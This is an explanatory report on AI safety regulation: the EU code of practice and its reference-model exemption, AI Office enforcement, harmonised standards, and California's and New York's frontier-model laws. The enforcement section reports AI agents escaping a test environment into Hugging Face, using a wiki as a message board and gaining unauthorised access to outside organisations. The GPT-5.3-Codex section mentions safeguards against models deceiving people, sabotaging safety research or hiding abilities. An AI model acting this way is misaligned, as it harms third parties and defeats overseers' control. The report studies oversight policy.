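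The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question. The provider must foresee no way for it to cause harm that is materially different from the reference model's. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible errors and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no other known difference that could make it materially more dangerous.

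Suppose a provider released model A in May 2025 and now wants to release a cheaper model B. For simplicity, each compulsory risk has one benchmark, and one-point differences are negligible.

| Risk | Model A | Model B | Similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 62 | 60 | Yes |
| Loss of control | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Cyber offence | 55 | 63 | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 47 | Yes |

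The provider needs external evaluators only for cyber offence. It still has to assess all four risks itself and send the AI Office a report with its reasons for treating B as similarly safe. It can't use the exemption from six-monthly updates, because that requires B to be similarly safe for every identified risk.

If the provider later connects B to software that can order laboratory supplies, the benchmark scores stay the same, but the comparison for biological weapons may no longer hold because B can now do something A couldn't. A careful provider would then bring in outside biology experts.

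Small increases are harder to deal with when they accumulate. If B is allowed to score two points more than A, C two points more than B, and so on, the fifth successor could score ten points more than A without an external evaluator having tested it for that risk. The code can be read as preventing this, because only a model that has completed the full assessment can become a new reference, and the code describes the steps B skipped as parts of that assessment. C would then have to be compared with A. The code isn't explicit on this point, so the AI Office should clarify it in guidance.

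If model A no longer qualifies as a reference model, perhaps because researchers discover a dangerous ability in it, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped for model B.

### Going without external evaluators

For cyber offence, B's provider can otherwise avoid external evaluation only by showing that it failed to find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days.

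A four-week call for applicants followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. A provider that starts its search six weeks before launch will struggle to describe it as early. The provider also has much influence over the outcome of the search, because it judges whether applicants have enough expertise and adequate information security.

A provider that finds no outside evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose its limit for cyber offence is 75 points and its normal margin is ten, so it accepts scores up to 65. B scores 63 and passes. If the provider widens the margin by three points because no outsider has tested B, the highest score it accepts falls to 62 and B fails. If it widens the margin by only one point, B still passes. The code doesn't specify how much the missing evaluation should count, so the provider decides,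 unless the AI Office objects.

Under a separate security exemption in the code, a provider needn't protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption also means each stronger open-weight release reduces the number of models providers have to guard.

### Who signed

In August 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, and the safety chapter may have little practical effect on them because it matters only for the most advanced models.

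xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. When it announced this in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The objection about legal uncertainty is the weaker one, since a company that doesn't sign knows even less about what the Commission will accept. The objection that the code goes beyond the Act is hard to assess as a whole, because Article 55 clearly requires testing and incident reports but doesn't mention executives' responsibilities or a healthy risk culture, which the code also covers.

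Meta signed the later code for marking AI-generated content and xAI did not, the opposite of their positions on the general-purpose AI code. Their choices therefore seem to depend more on the particular duties in each code than on any general view of voluntary codes.

DeepSeek and Alibaba were also missing from the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared eight companies' practices with the code and named published safety frameworks for five of them, including Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Meta at least has a document it can compare with the code if the Commission asks how it complies.

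The number of companies with duties under Article 55 may grow. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chairs wrote the safety chapter for about five to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it, because commitments designed for a few rich companies would be a poor fit for many smaller ones.

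### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Article 55 duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider for a misleading answer as well as for breaking the underlying duty (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

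The Office began with a small staff. The chairs had wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 in late July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, an MEP who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

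On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers got a request, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the Office. This suggests that the Office was partly trying to find out which providers had prepared at all.

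In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, whose agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the code's deadlines, if the episode was serious enough for them to apply. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

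The Office sent those two companies requests about their agents' break-ins after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Anthropic case involved unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Both companies have signed the code, so signing does not protect a provider from close questioning after an incident.

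Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, which could leave out a model that escapes during testing. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", and the code's signatories have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life. If the exclusion applies, the Commission could enforce little of what the code requires before release, although a model can cause serious harm at that stage.

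Accounts of the first four months mention no fines, no findings that a provider had broken Article 55, and no official assessments of how well individual signatories comply. The Commission has to monitor whether participants achieve the code's objectives, but Article 56 requires it to publish only its assessment of the code's adequacy. The AI Office receives full safety reports, but the public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

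The Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, with the first review due by July 2027. Signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the new version, and could decline if they found it too strict.

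## Harmonised technical standards

Frontier model providers still use the code of practice because no harmonised standard covers their models. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026 and covers high-risk AI systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or as safety components of products that EU law already regulates.

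### From a request to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, the EU legislature has set broad essential requirements in much of its product law and left private standards bodies to work out the technical details in standards. *When the technical meets the political*, a law professor's article reposted on johansen.se, cites a Commission estimate of more than 3,600 such standards in 30 years, covering sectors with over €1.5 trillion in annual trade.

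The AI Act uses the same process:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more European standards bodies. For AI, it chose the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021.
3. The draft goes out for an enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and anyone can comment. A formal vote on the revised text normally follows.
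4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission assesses whether it matches the Act and the request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then gain the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers.

Parliament or a member state can still object after the citation, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

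Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can instead use another standard or its own method and show that it meets the legal requirement.

In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite the technical content. It also said that its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and explain the law to the experts.

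They assess the finished text against a checklist. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources. A standard that met all these conditions would do much to settle what "adequate" means.

### Common specifications as the fallback

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write the technical details itself, as common specifications, if three conditions are met. First, it must have requested a harmonised standard. Second, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, ignored part of the request or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. Third, no suitable citation can be expected within a reasonable time.

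Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

Governments want the Commission to use its power to adopt common specifications sparingly. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2025), a negotiating text on other product laws, calls them an "exceptional fall-back solution". The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was worried about the delays to the standards but had no plans to write common specifications for AI. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider only if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it gives providers no presumption of conformity.

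### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission made its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and replaced it with an updated one in 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

The Commission also considered whether an existing text could be used for the Act's requirement of a quality management system. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission rejected it because its aim and understanding of risk were different. The European drafts concern risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to the company itself.

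By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were so far behind schedule that they decided to allow a draft to be published without a formal vote if its enquiry succeeds. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this measure as exceptional and temporary. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so a standard may be published with a serious flaw that someone has already pointed out.

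The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to be completed. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that a formal vote ended on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently didn't take the shortcut of skipping that vote. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October.

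The other main standards are further behind. The risk management draft went to enquiry in May 2026. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight went to enquiry on 28 May, more than 15 months late, and is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry on 7 May, about eight months late, and is forecast to be published on 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

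The European Union's amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites the late standards and the late designation of national authorities as reasons.

The new dates leave little room for further delay. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on its forecast date and takes equally long, the Commission will cite it around the end of August 2027, three months before the first duties apply. Companies that would prefer later duties have experts on the committee, which creates a bad incentive even if nobody has delayed anything on purpose.

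### What the drafts require

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the October 2025 enquiry draft of the quality management standard, is mainly about how a company organises its work. It requires the provider to write a compliance strategy, assign responsibilities, control its documents, monitor products after release and review the whole system regularly. The provider must also make a specific role responsible for approving risk control measures.

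An auditor can check all of this from records and interviews, but the provider sets its own quality objectives. The draft requires these objectives to be verifiable and to take account of the law, but it does not set a performance level for any AI system.

The draft also shows how hard the Commission's checklist is to follow. It has separate clauses on the provider's resources and on the competence of its staff, the two subjects the checklist tells drafters to avoid. The Commission cited the finished standard anyway, probably because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, and describing one requires discussing the company.

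The risk management draft matters more for a word like "adequate", because it deals with how much risk may remain. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires a provider to:

- set criteria for acceptable risk;
- identify what could go wrong, including through foreseeable misuse, whether intentional or not;
- estimate how probable and how severe each harm is;
- test the system and add controls;
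- judge whether the remaining risks, separately and together, are acceptable;
- collect information after release and act on it.

The draft's scope clause settles the question of performance levels. Providers must establish objective criteria, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applications. Before testing, company A sets a limit of 3% on the share of qualified applicants its software may wrongly reject, and company B sets a limit of 8%. In testing, A's software wrongly rejects 2% and B's wrongly rejects 6%. Both companies have met their own criteria and could have followed the procedure correctly, although B's error rate is three times A's.

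An auditor can still challenge B, because its criterion has to be objective and the draft requires providers to take the state of the art into account. If most competitors reject only 2% or 3%, the auditor can ask why B considers 8% acceptable. The draft requires B to have a written answer, but leaves B and the auditor to argue about whether that answer is good enough.

Harmonised standards affect a word like "adequate" much as the code of practice for general-purpose models does. They replace the vague question of whether a safeguard is good enough with narrower ones, such as whether the provider set a limit in advance, had evidence for it and met it. An inspector can check most of these, but still has no official figure with which to reject a limit that is too generous.

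This is defensible because the same standard has to cover exam-marking software, medical devices and systems that control power stations, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. A standards committee could write a separate standard for each sector, with numerical error limits. It could also prescribe a common way of measuring errors without setting a limit, which would at least make A's 2% comparable with B's 6%.

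The risk management draft may not satisfy the Commission in its present form. It lets each provider choose its own limit, which leaves considerable room for the arbitrary choices that the checklist is supposed to prevent.

The cybersecurity draft could do more to define "adequate" than the general standard on risk, if the published version contains usable criteria. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue, the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a particular goal related to a vulnerability. A regulator has to answer a very similar question about any safeguard.

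### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40 of the Act, compliance with harmonised standards can create a presumption of conformity with the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The presumption doesn't extend to the marking duty in Article 50 or the bans in Article 5, so a standard for image filters couldn't create a presumption that a provider's safeguards against sexual deepfakes were "reasonable and adequate".

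Such a standard could still be useful as evidence. Under the preamble to the deepfake ban, adequate measures have to match the state of the art, and a published standard is a convenient record of what experts consider normal. If a standard described a test for nudification filters, an authority could ask why a provider hadn't run it. A provider that had passed the test would have a good argument that its measures were adequate, but would still need to show that its filter worked in its own product.

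The definition of "state of the art" would then matter. The risk management draft uses the definition from the Commission's marking guidelines, which is weaker than the one in the code of practice for general-purpose models. An image generator with a mediocre filter might therefore meet it if other generators' filters were no better.

There is a small doubt about whether even EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, which is in Section 3. A 2025 copy of the European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The 2026 amending law is drafted on the assumption that standards can create a presumption for both sections,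 and authorities will probably accept that reading, but a careful provider would still keep its own evidence of compliance.

For frontier models, the obstacle is that the Commission hasn't requested a harmonised standard on systemic risk, although Article 40 allows one. Its requests of 2023 and 2025 both concern high-risk systems. The amending law requires the Commission to make another request, but only for texts that help providers of high-risk AI in regulated products comply with two sets of rules at once. CEN and CENELEC therefore have no mandate to write a harmonised standard for Article 55.

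Common specifications can't fill this gap either, since the Commission may write them only after a request has failed.

Almost 41 months passed between the first request for AI standards and the first citation. At the same speed, a request for a frontier standard made in January 2027 would lead to a citation in mid-2030. The AI Office could revise its code of practice once or twice before then.

The delay would matter less for standards on encrypting a model's weights or recording test results, because those methods change fairly slowly. A list of attacks that a model's safeguards must withstand would probably be out of date by the day it was published.

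### Whether private committees should write these texts

One objection to the power of standards bodies is that a private committee writes a text that helps decide whether companies have obeyed the law, while some of those companies' employees sit on the committee. The EU Court of Justice has dealt with parts of this problem in two cases.

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as a dispute between an Irish builder and its supplier of crushed rock. The EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, so it can interpret the standard. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard didn't bind a national court deciding whether the rock was fit for purpose under ordinary sales law. An AI provider therefore can't assume that following a harmonised standard will protect it when a customer sues.

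The Court defended the system partly by arguing that the Commission subjects the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission accepts this responsibility and cites its assessments and its officials' presence at JTC 21. Seven officials had registered as observers by early 2026, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and the Commission refused because of copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, as Euronews reported.

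The Commission considers itself obliged to disclose a standard once it has cited it. This has applied to EN 18286 since October 2026, although iTeh Standards still sells the text. A small company that doesn't want to pay should be able to ask the Commission for a copy. This is an improvement, but less convenient than a free download.

The Commission takes the opposite view on drafts, minutes and agendas. These documents have no legal effect, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on such documents.

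Anjinho was investigating a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and wanted the committee to publish its members' affiliations and its consultants' clients.

The Commission replied by citing a survey that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also argued that industry's central role was reasonable because companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

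The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a hypothetical committee of 20 academics, 10 officials, 5 campaigners, 17 independents and 48 company employees, the first four groups have a majority of 52 out of 100. But if ten of the independents earn their living by advising technology companies, 58 members have ties to industry. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to attend every meeting and draft the text, which a large company can pay someone to do.

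Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' employers. JTC 21's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

Organisations representing small businesses, workers and consumers also take part in the committee's work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards. The European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards in all fields, and the trade unions €366,000.

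The complaint about secrecy is therefore better founded than the complaint about domination, which outsiders can't properly test. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force it to comply.

Engineers have the expertise to decide how to measure an error rate, but they have no special authority over value judgements, such as how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject or how to weigh discrimination against convenience. The Commission responds that its own assessment, objections from Parliament or member states, and public comments provide enough control. Public comments are a weaker safeguard as long as CEN and CENELEC can postpone responding to them until the next version.

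The risk management draft lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. An annex covers how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so providers don't have to follow it. The companies that sell the systems therefore make the hardest value judgements, which is hardly more democratic than leaving them to the committee's engineers.

A numerical limit would be much more useful to an inspector, but it would strengthen the objection to letting a private committee choose it. The Commission could avoid that objection by setting the limits in common specifications, with member states scrutinising them, and asking the standards bodies only for test methods.

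## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

California and New York also let AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but a large developer is legally required to follow the safety framework in which it publishes that decision. The state can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't, even if nobody was harmed. Signatories of the EU's code of practice write a similar document, though the AI Office can question what they put in it.

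### What California enforces

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires a safety framework only from developers above its thresholds for training computation and revenue. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computation total, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting its training into stages.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An attack that a human hacker closely directs seems to fall outside the definition,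 however much the model helps.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels the company treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A promise to invite outside assessors "when useful" would meet the requirement for that subject, though it commits the company to almost nothing.

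A large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part when it releases a new model. It must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. This protection matters because an outsider usually can't tell whether a company ran a test it had promised.

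Only the Attorney General can sue, and the statute doesn't explain how to count violations. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about every 53 minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably deter such a company more than the penalty would.

### New York's additions

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, repeats most of these requirements, effective 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same ten subjects but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That gives New York a better argument against an empty framework, although the Act doesn't define how much detail is enough.

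Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to pay the office's running costs and sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

The office's power to write regulations expressly includes adding reporting and publication duties, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The office could probably require every framework to state a bypass rate for the company's safeguards. It would have more trouble setting a maximum rate, because the Act doesn't require companies to have adequate safeguards, so the maximum would have no such duty to implement.

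### The duties that both states dropped

Both legislatures had earlier passed bills that required good safeguards as well as kept promises.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on safeguards | Reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Follow own framework | Follow own framework |
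| Release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Prohibited | No separate ban | No separate ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation, for the most serious violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a company's framework requires one test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, while its competitors all run ten. The company runs its test, finds nothing and releases the model. It has followed its framework, so it has complied with SB 53 on this point. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that a reasonably careful developer would have tested more.

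The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four factors for courts to consider in such a case, none of them conclusive: the quality of the company's safety protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated risks. The bill also required yearly independent audits and a protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

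Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and dozens of current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. Michigan Public (2024) reported that they considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and implement reasonable safeguards. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters.

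Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that "reasonable care" was too vague.

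The first objection, that the law misses dangerous small models, also applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold that excludes even more companies. SB 53 differs mainly in demanding little of the companies it covers, which answers the complaint about strict standards. The earlier bill's sponsors called its veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world".

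According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030 to check that they followed their own protocols. The final law only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further amendments.

In New York, the argument was more directly about open-ended wording. The RAISE Act's sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025), writing for the technology trade association NetChoice, argued that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. Hedger also called standards such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with countless uses.

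The car comparison supports Gounardes's position at least as much as NetChoice's. Carmakers aren't held responsible when drivers speed, but they have to fit seatbelts because crashes are foreseeable. NetChoice's complaint about ambiguity is stronger, since the bill gave developers no way to check in advance whether their safeguards were "appropriate".

Berman and Oberfield (2025) reported in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it on California's model. The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment because it gave companies "clearer expectations" across state lines.

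The rewrite removed the duty to have "appropriate safeguards" instead of making it more specific. It also removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Companies gained certainty mainly because the state stopped asking whether their safeguards were good enough.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's law faced its first public test about a month after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first OpenAI model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, the document in which OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated "high" until it has implemented safeguards against the risk.

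The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, although OpenAI's framework required such safeguards. OpenAI had introduced separate safeguards against hackers, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the safety report published with the model. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

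If the safeguards were missing, OpenAI kept its promise only if it was right about both the wording and the model:

| | A "high" cybersecurity rating is enough | Long-range autonomy is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The model has long-range autonomy | Breach | Breach |
| The model lacks it | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to go rogue, but that doesn't show that the framework contained this condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI also had to explain the condition in a separate report, which suggests that an ordinary reader wouldn't have found it in the framework.

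The evidence about the model was uncertain too. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI stated in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity, but it treated the model as though it did. It was therefore much more cautious about the model's hacking ability than about its autonomy. This difference weakens OpenAI's position, but it would be a legal violation only if the framework required the same caution for both.

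SB 53 has no rule for interpreting ambiguous frameworks. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they often read unclear penal laws in the defendant's favour. The Act's instruction to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes helps the state. OpenAI couldn't excuse a broken promise under the Act's good-faith exception, which covers only misleading statements.

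The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project couldn't sue under SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law required so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

SB 1047 required a protocol that outsiders could check, which was meant to prevent this kind of argument. California could add that requirement to SB 53 without deciding how safe a model has to be. At present, a company's lawyers have a good reason to prefer vague promises, because vague wording gives the company a defence against penalties that precise wording would expose it to.

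### When a company changes its framework

OpenAI could also have avoided the argument by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The new version may be weaker, and nobody has to approve the justification.

The 30 days that a company has to publish a change to its framework create another uncertainty. Suppose a company weakens its framework on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and publishes the change three weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the earlier published version still bound the company on Tuesday, because the law requires a developer to comply with a framework that the public can read. The company could reply that the law expressly gives it 30 days to publish. The legislature could settle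 this by making changes effective only on publication.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. It removed the unilateral commitments to pause that were in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' capabilities to the safeguards they need. Its main reason was that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued.

This is a serious argument, because a pause at Anthropic wouldn't slow its competitors and might reduce its influence over how the industry treats risk. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and outsiders can't rely on the promise if the company can withdraw it at that point.

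On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's November report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they probably didn't all want Anthropic to restore the commitment.

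Eight days before the statement, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if AI has sped up the company's progress enough or is expected to. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

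Counting expected progress makes the threshold stricter, because a company can cross it before the acceleration has happened. But it also makes the threshold harder to check, because whether a company has crossed it can depend on the company's own forecast. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to internal data, estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR also concluded that the company had understated the acceleration.

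Since the February change, meeting a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to pause on its own. A company can therefore make its framework much weaker while keeping a demanding threshold, by changing what happens when a model crosses it. An inspector comparing two versions of a framework has to check the consequences as well as the thresholds.

### Amodei's proposal for government control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), under which legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The legislation would also let the government block risky training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

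Amodei's plan would partly solve the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment, because its American competitors would have to wait too. The government could also stop a developer that considers its own risks acceptable, whereas SB 53 lets that developer proceed. The word "risky" would still need a definition, and if officials took it from the companies' frameworks, they would give much of that power back to the companies.

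Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large laboratories would have great influence over the tests, and they can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can.

The charge of capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. A threshold like SB 53's would exempt most small companies from the costs. The waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Capture is a more realistic danger in the choice of tests, where the government would depend heavily on the companies' expertise.

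### The threat of federal preemption

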